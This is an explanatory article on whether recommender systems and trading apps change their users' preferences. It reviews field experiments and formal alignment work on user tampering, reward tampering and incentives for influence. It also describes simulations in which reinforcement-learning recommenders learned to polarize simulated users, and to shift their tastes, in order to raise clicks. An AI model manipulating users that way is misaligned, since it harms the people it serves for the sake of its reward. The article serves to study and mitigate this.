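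People can thus remain heavy users while still wanting to use less. Those who received the payments also came closer to their ideal level of phone use. The reduction they still wanted shrank by about nine percentage points, so their stated ideal fell by less than their actual use, if it fell at all. They also reported spending about eight fewer minutes a day on the same services on other devices, where nobody was paying them to cut down. This is modest evidence that the reduction carried over to other devices, though it relies on people's memory.

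A broker or regulator could copy the design by paying a random group of customers not to trade for three weeks and then tracking their trading. If they traded less for months afterward, that would show that trading is habit-forming. It would not show that notifications or confetti had created the habit, because the experiment would change how much people traded but not the app's features.

### Ratings that drift toward a number

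Other experiments ask people directly how much they like something. At a 2011 workshop, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues presented *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, which tested whether a recommender system's prediction influences a person's own rating. They expected *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgments to move toward a number they have just seen.

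In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Most of them saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give, but the researchers had set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high number before watching gave the episode an average of 3.48, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number and 3.22 for those who saw no number.

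In a second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered a real recommender system's predictions by 1.5 points and got similar results. In a third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had altered by various amounts. People's ratings moved about 0.35 points in the same direction for each point of alteration.

The first experiment included people who saw the system's number only after watching the show, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who saw it beforehand. The number couldn't have changed how much they enjoyed an episode that had already ended, so Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that it probably acts while people are working out their answer. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers described the system as being in an early stage of development, so people were not just copying the number. They seem to have treated it as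 evidence of what they ought to think.

The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference". On this view, people often have no fixed opinion of a sitcom and form one when asked, so the rating did influence a preference, but one formed only seconds earlier.

Some of the drift is a change in how people report their opinions. Bockstedt explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that the bias can shrink when people see a percentage but answer in words, such as "loved it" or "hated it". A change in enjoyment should show up in either format.

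People gave all of these ratings immediately after the show or the joke, so the ratings don't measure whether the influence lasted. Anchoring of other judgments fades fairly quickly. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), researchers anchored people's estimates of household donations and of the chance of a recession, then questioned 895 of them again about nine days later. The effect was still detectable but had weakened substantially.

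In three experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021, *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*) found that a list of recommended items had no discernible effect on how people rated those items. Lists that also showed predicted ratings did bias people's ratings. This is consistent with the evidence from trading, where lists clearly influence which stocks people buy, because a list can bring a stock to an investor's attention without making her like it more.

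### Switching a feed on and off

Social media experiments last longer and measure political opinions, which people hold more firmly. An opinion about policy combines beliefs with preferences, so a change in opinion is only partial evidence of a change in what someone wants.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added other posts and reordered everything. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the study could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

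Switching on the algorithm moved people's views in a conservative direction. For instance, 25.2% of those who switched to it considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was small but statistically significant, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and affective polarization (the difference in how warmly people feel toward the two parties) did not change.

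Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views, even though that part of the study was three times as large. The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would keep seeing such posts after turning it off.

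The same could happen on a trading app. Suppose a list of big movers leads Denise to add thirty volatile stocks to her watchlist. If the app then drops the list of big movers, she will still get an alert whenever one of the thirty moves by 5%. Her trading could stay high for months because of the watchlist, without any change in her preferences.

Gauthier and colleagues inferred this persistence by comparing different people, rather than by switching the algorithm on and later off for the same users. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to algorithms in general. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality traits such as a desire for control could still affect the results.

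Their explanation could still explain earlier results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Because the experiment only switched the algorithms off, it can't rule out that they had influenced people earlier, just as removing confetti from an app today would not show how it affected people in 2019.

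Stronger interventions have had political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In the other, researchers changed people's affective polarization by using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in their X feeds. Both interventions altered what people saw more directly than changing a feed setting does, and deactivation also cut people off from the accounts they already followed.

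### What a direct test would measure

The studies differ greatly in how long they followed people and in which signs of lasting change they could detect.

| Study | Longest measurement | After the cause ended | In another setting | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | One survey | Not tested | Not tested | Many invested beyond their stated risk appetite |
| Kalda and colleagues | Over two years | Not tested | Little or no extra risk on other devices | Not asked |
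| Moldon and colleagues | One year | Long streaks became rarer | Not tested | Not asked |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks after payments | A fifth to a third of the effect remained | Slightly less use on other devices | Ideal use fell less than actual use |
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Minutes | Not tested | Not tested | Ratings moved toward the prediction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | No reversal among long-term users | New follows also changed the chronological feed | Policy views shifted, party identification did not |

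A broker could run a much better test on its own new customers. It would randomly give half of them the usual notifications, lists and animations, and the other half a plain version of the app. After six months, it would move a random half of the first group to the plain version. Any difference from then on between the customers it moved and those who had used the plain version from the start would be a lasting effect of the earlier exposure to those features.

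Suppose that customers who have always had the plain app make two trades a month, while those with the features make three. If customers who lose the features make 2.6 trades in the following month and 2.1 by the end of the year, the effect is fading as a habit would. If they are still making 2.6 a year later, something more durable than a habit has changed.

A lasting difference in trading might only come from a watchlist or portfolio full of volatile stocks, which gives its owner more reasons to trade. The broker could clear everyone's watchlist at the switch, but it couldn't reasonably sell their shares. Researchers would therefore need to observe a new decision outside the app. They could give each customer $100 to invest on a plain, unfamiliar website, with clear information about the risks and a day to think about it. They could also ask customers for permission to see their trades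 at other brokers.

Customers would answer the same questions before they first used the app, at six months and at the end. Some questions would ask for forecasts, such as how a stock that rose 10% today will do next month. If the two groups choose differently because their forecasts differ, the app has changed their beliefs. Other questions would ask customers how much they want to trade and how much risk they want to take with their savings. Researchers should avoid the app's own formats, because a number on a screen can easily influence the next answer. They could also offer a tool for limiting one's own trades or alerts, because people who use it reveal a meta-preference that a questionnaire might miss.

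The best evidence of a changed preference would be a group of customers who had lost the features months ago, made the same forecasts as everyone else, and still chose more risk or more trading after a day's thought. Even then, the app might only have met a demand they already had, a possibility Kalda and colleagues raise about smartphones. Researchers could also ask customers at the start whether they would welcome such a change.

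By a standard calculation, the test would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, slightly less than the shift in X users' policy views. A broker with millions of customers could easily include that many. The researchers would also have to follow up with customers who closed their accounts, since the people a feature annoyed or bankrupted might be the first to leave.

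Academics could run a weaker version without a broker's help, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. Robinhood lets customers turn off price alerts, so researchers could pay a random group to do so. But existing customers may already have the habits and watchlists that the alerts encouraged. If trading apps work like X's feed, turning the alerts off could have no effect even if turning them on once did. Researchers would do better to recruit people who are about to open their first account.

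## Formal models of when a system gains by changing its user

No study has yet shown that a trading app changed what its customers want. AI alignment researchers instead ask when software rewarded for engagement would earn more reward by changing its users than by serving them as they are. They can answer much of this question with a diagram and some arithmetic, because it concerns incentives rather than any particular company.

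Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms are typically designed to maximize the chance that people click on what they see. Russell argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a skeptical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the basis for such a bold claim.

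Formal models can test Russell's claim about incentives, though they can't show what any real platform does. Suppose a reader with varied interests clicks on three of every ten articles, however well the software chooses them, while a committed partisan clicks on six. Software that could turn the varied reader into a partisan would double the clicks it gets from that reader. Making a user more predictable isn't enough to increase clicks, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable. A broker paid for each trade would gain from a customer who trades more, whether or not anyone can predict what she buys.

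### States, actions, rewards and policies

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe recommendation as a *Markov decision process*, the standard way to set up a problem for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximize total reward). It has these parts:

- The **state** is what the software has on record about the current situation, such as how often a person clicked on each topic in the last hour, six hours and day.
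- An **action** is what the software does next, such as recommending an article.
- The **reward** is a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The **transition function** gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- A **discount factor** sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9 a day, a click tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a click today, and one the day after is worth 0.81.

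The software learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. On a trading app, the state might be Denise's recent trades and taps, the action whether to send her an alert, and the reward the revenue from her trades.

A record of a user's clicks leaves out her preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why that matters with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The software has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To predict what happens next, the model needs a hidden variable for the interests that the records don't capture.

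Kasirzadeh and Evans call this variable θᵀ and use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably to describe it. If an app made Denise overconfident without changing what she wants, that would still be a change in the hidden variable under their model.

### A path that runs through the user

A *causal influence diagram* shows how a system's choices can affect its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines three kinds of node: decisions, which the system makes; utilities, which it is trained to maximize; and structure nodes, which represent everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses.

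Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → next clicks → reward
- recommendation → hidden preferences → later clicks → reward

The designers intended the shorter path, in which the software recommends something and the person clicks on it. On the longer path, the recommendation changes the person's interests, which affects what she clicks on later.

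Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can affect its reward through that variable. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Even with such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers assigned to the diagram. For example, a cooking video might give someone a taste for cooking, but the software gains nothing if she then clicks on cooking videos exactly as often as she used to click on travel videos.

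The diagram is therefore more useful for ruling the problem out than for showing that it exists. Its conclusions also depend on which arrows the researchers draw. Kasirzadeh and Evans include the arrow from recommendations to hidden preferences because what people read may plausibly change their interests, but they don't propose a model of how this happens. For trading apps, the missing follow-up studies would have to establish whether that arrow exists.

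### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two steps, to separate what a system could learn from what it has learned.

User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some point. This means that its recommendations can change those preferences and that some such change would raise its expected reward. Tampering can occur only if it is learnable, but learnability doesn't guarantee it. For example, the system may have too little data to learn it.

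A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Formally, π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*) for some state *s*, where π is the actual policy and π′ is the hypothetical one.

Suppose a broker's software sends Denise an alert on a Monday. The broker then trains a second copy in a simulated world where alerts can make her trade that day but can't affect her tastes. If the second copy would not send the alert on the same Monday, given the same records, the original exploits user tampering. This comparison is easy to make with simulated users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that software they trained on such users learned to tamper. Nobody can switch off the effect of alerts on real customers' tastes, so a regulator could not apply the definition directly.

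The definition is also broader than its name suggests. Suppose the software learns to send fewer alerts because too many would put Denise off trading for good. If alerts couldn't affect her tastes, it would learn to send more. Because of that difference, its policy counts as exploiting user tampering, although it has only learned to avoid annoying her. A finding of user tampering shows that a policy takes account of its effects on people's preferences, but doesn't show whether those effects are bad.

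### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Alignment researchers had already studied a problem that sounds similar, called *reward-function tampering*, in which a system changes how its own results are scored. For example, a warehouse robot might earn points according to settings in a file, and learn to edit the file so that standing still earns full marks. The settings the designers intended stay the same whatever the robot does, but the robot is trained on the score from the edited file.

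When a recommender system changes its users, it changes how often they click but not its reward function, under which a click is still worth 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering" because changing the users, who are part of the system's environment, alters which states tend to follow which actions.

Three proposed fixes for reward-function tampering rely on an assumption called *uninformativity*: the hidden quantity the designers care about has no direct effect on what the system observes next. For a recommender system, this would mean that people's preferences have no effect on their clicks. But clicks are useful to the software only because they reflect preferences, and without information about which recommendations had succeeded, it could not learn what to recommend.

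A fourth fix might work for trading apps. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, instead of the user's actual clicks. A broker could build a model of Denise's preferences in January and score every later alert by the response that model predicts. Giving her a taste for volatile stocks in March would then not raise the software's score.

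Kasirzadeh and Evans see two difficulties. The company would need a detailed model of each person's preferences, and it would have to let that model change as people develop new interests for their own reasons. If someone became interested in politics through a friend, a system that relied on the old model would keep showing her very little about it.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that whether the fix works may depend on how the company obtained the model. Companies commonly build such models by predicting clicks from past data, which already reflect how recommendations influenced past users. If earlier customers who received daily alerts were trading heavily by June, the model may predict that Denise will do the same. The software would then earn reward for sending her daily alerts, so the training data would have brought back the incentive that the fix was meant to remove.

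### When the person's own evaluation changes

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the reward is always a click. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general case, in which the reward represents how a person evaluates what the system does, and that evaluation can change.

The model, called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has states, actions and transitions, like an ordinary Markov decision process. But it has a reward function for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. The same event can therefore earn a different reward depending on whether the person evaluates it before or after such a change.

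A cognitive state includes anything that affects a person's evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad term because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate these influences. For example, someone who clicks on a misleading headline will appear to like misleading headlines. An incentive to change a person's cognitive state may therefore be an incentive to misinform her or wear her down, not necessarily to change her preferences.

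In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His evaluations are as follows.

| Bob's current outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

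Bob strongly objects to the first dose, which scores −100. By the next step he has become a conspiracy theorist, so every later dose scores +100. After two steps the system's total is 0, compared with 20 if it had done nothing. After three steps its total is 100, compared with 30. A system that maximizes the total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob and keep him converted.

A stronger objection would only delay this. If the first dose scored −1,000, influencing Bob would still come out ahead from the 13th step.

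The result depends on scoring each step by Bob's outlook at that moment. If every step were scored by his original outlook, each dose would lower the score by 100 and the system would never begin. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which evaluation should count. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the user's evaluation at each moment, because each click reflects the user's outlook at the time.

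One objection to the example is that it adds numbers from two different versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether such a sum is meaningful. A company adding up revenue doesn't have this problem, because a dollar from the changed Denise is worth as much to it as a dollar from the original one. A broker's software can therefore add the two without anyone deciding which Denise is better off.

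Carroll and colleagues also need a baseline, because people change even without a system's influence. They say an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. But it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean for a system like a trading app, which can stop sending notifications but still has to show something on its home screen.

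### Why longer horizons can favor influence

Bob's case illustrates a more general result about the horizon, the number of future steps a system counts when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues proved that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain result.
- The person has exactly two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
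- The system can reach a situation in which a particular action switches the person to the second, and the person can never switch back.
- After the switch, some policy earns a higher average reward in the long run than any policy that avoids the switch.

Suppose that a system loses 200 units of reward in total while changing a person, then gains two extra units per step. It makes up the loss after 100 of those steps, and every further step is a net gain. A larger loss or a smaller gain per step delays the break-even point but can't remove it.

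Bob doesn't satisfy these conditions, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing. The system still gains by influencing him, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Most of the theorem's assumptions fit real customers poorly. People change gradually and unpredictably, sometimes change back, and can close their accounts. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "long enough" is. If a broker had to wait 40 years to profit from changing a customer, the result would be true but irrelevant to the broker. And it concerns the best possible policy, which a system trained on limited data may never find.

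### Why short horizons aren't safe either

Designers could remove some incentives to change users by building *myopic* systems, which count only the immediate reward. Such a system can't learn a five-step plan, and it won't accept a loss today for a gain next month.

But some kinds of influence benefit the system immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today than an honest one, but it disillusions the reader with the site's recommendations, so she responds to them less afterward. A system with a one-step horizon keeps choosing clickbait because it doesn't account for this later loss. A system that plans further ahead can account for it and choose ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

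Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A video site might stop using clickbait and start building habits in its users that take weeks to develop. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical case and note that nobody has established whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's system chose videos one at a time but tried to maximize how long people would watch during the whole session. In such a system, a video's predicted score depends on what happens after that video, including what the system will recommend next. The system still looks myopic, because it picks the video with the highest score. Each time the company retrains it on the results of its latest recommendations, the predictions reflect more of those later effects.

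Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if predictions are accurate and the environment is stable. In practice, predictions contain errors, audiences change, and companies filter and reorder recommendations for variety, all of which could weaken the effect.

The same reasoning applies to a broker that picks each notification by its predicted effect on the next 90 days of trading. The software may choose one notification at a time, with no plan for the customer, and still favor those that change her over several weeks.

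### An invented trading app

Suppose a broker is choosing between two versions of its app for Denise. The quiet version sends her no alerts, and the broker earns $1 a day from her trades. The prompting version sends her several alerts a day. For the first five days they irritate her and she trades less, so the broker earns only 50 cents a day. From the sixth day on, the alerts have changed her, and she trades enough to bring in $3 a day.

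| Days counted | Total from quiet app | Total from prompting app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 6 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 7 | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| 30 | $30.00 | $77.50 |

Prompting overtakes the quiet app from day 7. A system that counts a month's revenue would therefore choose prompting, while one that counts only a day's revenue would choose the quiet app every morning, and Denise would never change.

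An A/B test also has a horizon, which is the length of time the company measures the results. A five-day test of these two versions would favor the quiet app, and a two-week test would favor prompting by $29.50 to $14.

Over an unlimited period, the quiet app is worth more to the company only if each day's revenue counts for less than about 72% of the previous day's. No company discounts the future nearly that steeply.

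The result is more sensitive to how long Denise remains a customer after she changes. Suppose she trades heavily for 20 days, loses most of her money and closes her account. The prompting app then earns a total of $62.50, and the quiet app overtakes it on day 63. If the broker had to commit to one version, prompting would earn more over horizons of 7 to 62 days and less over anything longer. A broker that judged its designs by revenue over a full year would have a financial reason not to prompt Denise.

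The reward depends only on how much Denise trades, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to favor changing her preferences over changing her attention only if the change in preferences would last longer or be easier to produce.

### Path-specific objectives

One proposed remedy is to stop rewarding the system for gains that come through changes in the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, first divide the system's environment into two parts. Designers can't easily say what they want the *delicate* part to be like, and deliberate action could easily damage it. Their example is people's political beliefs. The rest is robust, and the system may try to influence it in the usual way.

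A *path-specific objective* rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To compute it, the designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default behavior. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed that way, regardless of how the action actually affected it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into a river and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if she were still on the path. Pushing her then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path and earns 1. If she falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path,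 since it can respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

In a case this simple, the designers could penalize pushing people into rivers. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty. For preferences, writing that penalty would require a list of which tastes people ought to have.

Applied to the invented trading app, the method would score prompting as if Denise's preferences had developed with the quiet app. Prompting would then score 50 cents a day indefinitely, and the quiet app would score higher over every time horizon. The broker would give up $47.50 of actual revenue over 30 days. The method deliberately makes the system pass up reward it could have had, so a company whose income depends on trading would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

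Besides giving up revenue, designers would have to work out how Denise would respond on day ten if she had received ten days of alerts but her preferences had developed as though she had received none. No experiment can produce such a person. An A/B test can compare customers who received alerts with customers who didn't, but it can't separate the effect alerts have by changing preferences from their other effects. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify the quantity they want to maximize, except for effects over a single step. Designers would need a simulation or further assumptions, along with a correct causal diagram and some way to observe people's preferences.

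The method also removes only the incentive to change people, so the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Partly for this reason, Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence more broadly, to include predictable side effects.

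Finally, somebody has to decide what to treat as delicate. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. A broker would face harder choices. Its software would get no credit for teaching Denise to diversify if customers' beliefs were treated as delicate, but otherwise it could gain by persuading her that she has a talent for picking stocks.

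### What would have to be true of a broker

These models apply to a real trading app only if the app's behavior depends on results. Robinhood's alert for a 5% price move follows a fixed rule, so it can't adjust to its effect on customers. The process that produced the alert might still be an optimizing system if the company tested several thresholds and kept the one that led to the most trading.

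The effects of the app's prompts must also last long enough for the system to benefit. The evidence on this is mixed. In the study of a UK-licensed broker, the effect of messages on leverage faded within a day, so a long-horizon system would gain little from it. In the experiment that paid people to use social media less, the effects lasted for weeks, so trading habits that last as long are at least plausible.

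Those lasting effects must then produce a net gain in whatever the company measures. This is more likely at a broker that measures trades than at one that measures deposits or how many customers stay for years. Robinhood earns money from both trades and deposits, and the balance could differ from one customer to another. Someone with $240 to trade may be worth more to the company if she trades than if she doesn't, while someone with a large retirement account may be worth more if the company leaves her alone.

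The system's objective must also include the later gains. A company can do this without a long-horizon algorithm by choosing a metric such as revenue over 90 days.

Last, the system has to find the profitable strategy. In the invented example, it would have to keep prompting Denise for a week while earning less than it could have by leaving her alone. An algorithm that made a new choice each morning and scored each alert by that day's trades would probably stop prompting her before the week was over. An A/B test that kept customers on the same version for a month would find the strategy even if the software did no planning. A regulator judging whether a broker has an incentive to change its customers should therefore ask how long the broker's tests run and what they measure, even if the broker uses no AI.

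## Simulations of recommender systems and artificial users

A formal model can show that a recommender system would gain by changing its users, but not that a learning algorithm would discover how. Researchers can test this on artificial users without harming anyone, but they have to write the rule for how each user's tastes respond to recommendations. These simulations can therefore reveal what strategy an algorithm learns, but not how susceptible real users are to it, because the researchers' rule assumes the users' susceptibility.

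### A recommender that polarized people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a small political news service. Its recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The five users started with these chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
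|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The recommender had no access to these numbers. Its only inputs were how many articles it had recommended from each source and how many clicks they had received. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects those estimates by trial and error.

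With left-wing users, the recommender settled on a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly offered left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it switched to right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended mainly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped.

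This strategy is a clear case of user tampering. It also worked on four users who had not been part of the training, and it reappeared whenever Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender.

### The rule that made polarizing pay

Opposing articles polarized these simulated users because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed them to respond that way. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplied her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, and the reverse held for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They capped the chance of a click at 75% and describe the rule as greatly simplified.

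Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on the size of the factor. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. With a factor of 1.02, the second plan would get only 11.3, and the recommender would do better to show her only left-wing articles. For this user, the factor has to exceed about 1.026 before showing even one right-wing article increases the expected number of clicks. Over 300 recommendations instead of 30, a factor of 1.003 would be enough, which illustrates why longer horizons can favor influence.

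The centrist was an exception because the recommender simply gave this user what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that the recommender had learned where its actions had an effect. That is a fair reading, since an algorithm that tried to polarize everyone would have wasted recommendations on the centrist. But the simulation's polarization rule covered only left-wing and right-wing users, so centrists could not be polarized, and the result doesn't show whether real centrists are harder to influence.

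Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simple baseline that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards without a strategy of polarizing users, even though about three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing or right-wing user would have come from the opposing side. Such a strategy therefore seems to have added little reward. An algorithm that maximizes reward will adopt a strategy even for a small gain, so a company could sometimes prevent this behavior and lose little reward.

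The researchers deliberately used a basic version of Q-learning because, with enough training, it provably approaches the best possible policy. Versions that use neural networks are more practical for large companies but lack this guarantee. The simulation shows that tampering was the best policy with these simulated users and that a standard algorithm could find it. A commercial system with millions of articles and much noisier data might not find it.

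### Inferring tastes from choices

Kasirzadeh and Evans knew how their users' preferences changed because they had written the rule. A company doesn't know this about its customers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning it from records of what people were shown and what they chose. (Carroll and Russell, another of the authors, later worked on the paper with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.)

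The method starts from an assumed *choice model*, a formula for how preferences lead to choices. In the researchers' model, the probability of choosing a type of item is proportional to its share of what the person sees, multiplied by a weight that grows with how much the person likes it. Suppose Denise, the invented trading app customer, gives volatile stocks twice the weight of index funds. From a list that is half volatile stocks, she will pick one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who has no preference. From a list that is 90% volatile stocks, she will pick one 95% of the time, compared with 90%. The researchers therefore learn much more about her tastes from her choice from the balanced list.

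The choice model thus corrects for the list's effect on what Denise notices. That effect is the main rival explanation for much of the evidence from real trades. But the correction is only as accurate as the formula. If people tend to tap whatever is at the top, the model could count the effect of an item's position as a preference.

Next, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of 7,500 simulated users, each covering ten choices. The network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might now have. The choice model turns those probabilities into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the users' actual choices, without using any data on their preferences.

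To anticipate the effect of a new recommender, the researchers used the network to predict a user's preferences, simulated her choice from the new recommender's list, added that choice to her history and repeated the process. In the simulation, the network estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences changed. It still worked when the choice model was somewhat wrong, although larger errors made it less accurate.

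"Preferences" here means whatever hidden quantity best explains a person's current choices, so the network could record a change in beliefs as a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture long-term preferences and that real people's preference changes would also depend on their beliefs about the world.

### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues wanted to penalize a recommender for causing preference shifts that would not have happened anyway. Ideally, they would compare each user with a version of herself who could access and absorb all the available content. No such person exists, so they approximated the comparison with a recommender that chose content at random, and called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. This approximation is disputed.

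They then scored each item a user chose in three ways: by her current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with the random recommender. The first score is engagement, the usual target. The penalty for each of the other two is the amount by which it falls short of engagement. With weights *a* and *b* on the two penalties, the recommender maximizes

engagement − *a* × (engagement − initial) − *b* × (engagement − natural).

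If *a* and *b* are both one third, this is the average of the three scores, which is equivalent to the equal weighting Carroll and colleagues used. The recommender can still earn reward by changing a user's tastes, but it loses reward if the content would have displeased her earlier self.

The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for myopic recommenders and for ones trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning.

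| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving simulated users far from their original tastes. The items they ended up choosing had negative value when judged by the preferences they would have had if shown random content. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without solving it.

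With the penalty, long-horizon training produced much better scores on both of the other measures, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained the system on them. The 30% fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising or earns money on each trade would probably disagree.

A real company would also have to train the penalized system on estimated preferences. To try this, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender entirely on users simulated by their network, then tested it on the original users. It scored 5.48 for engagement, 5.61 by initial preferences and 4.43 by natural ones, so most of the benefit remained.

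The network was less reliable for auditing. It estimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's value, measured by natural preferences, at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. A company relying on such an audit might therefore identify the worse of two systems but still believe it was acceptable.

### Why these users were easy to move

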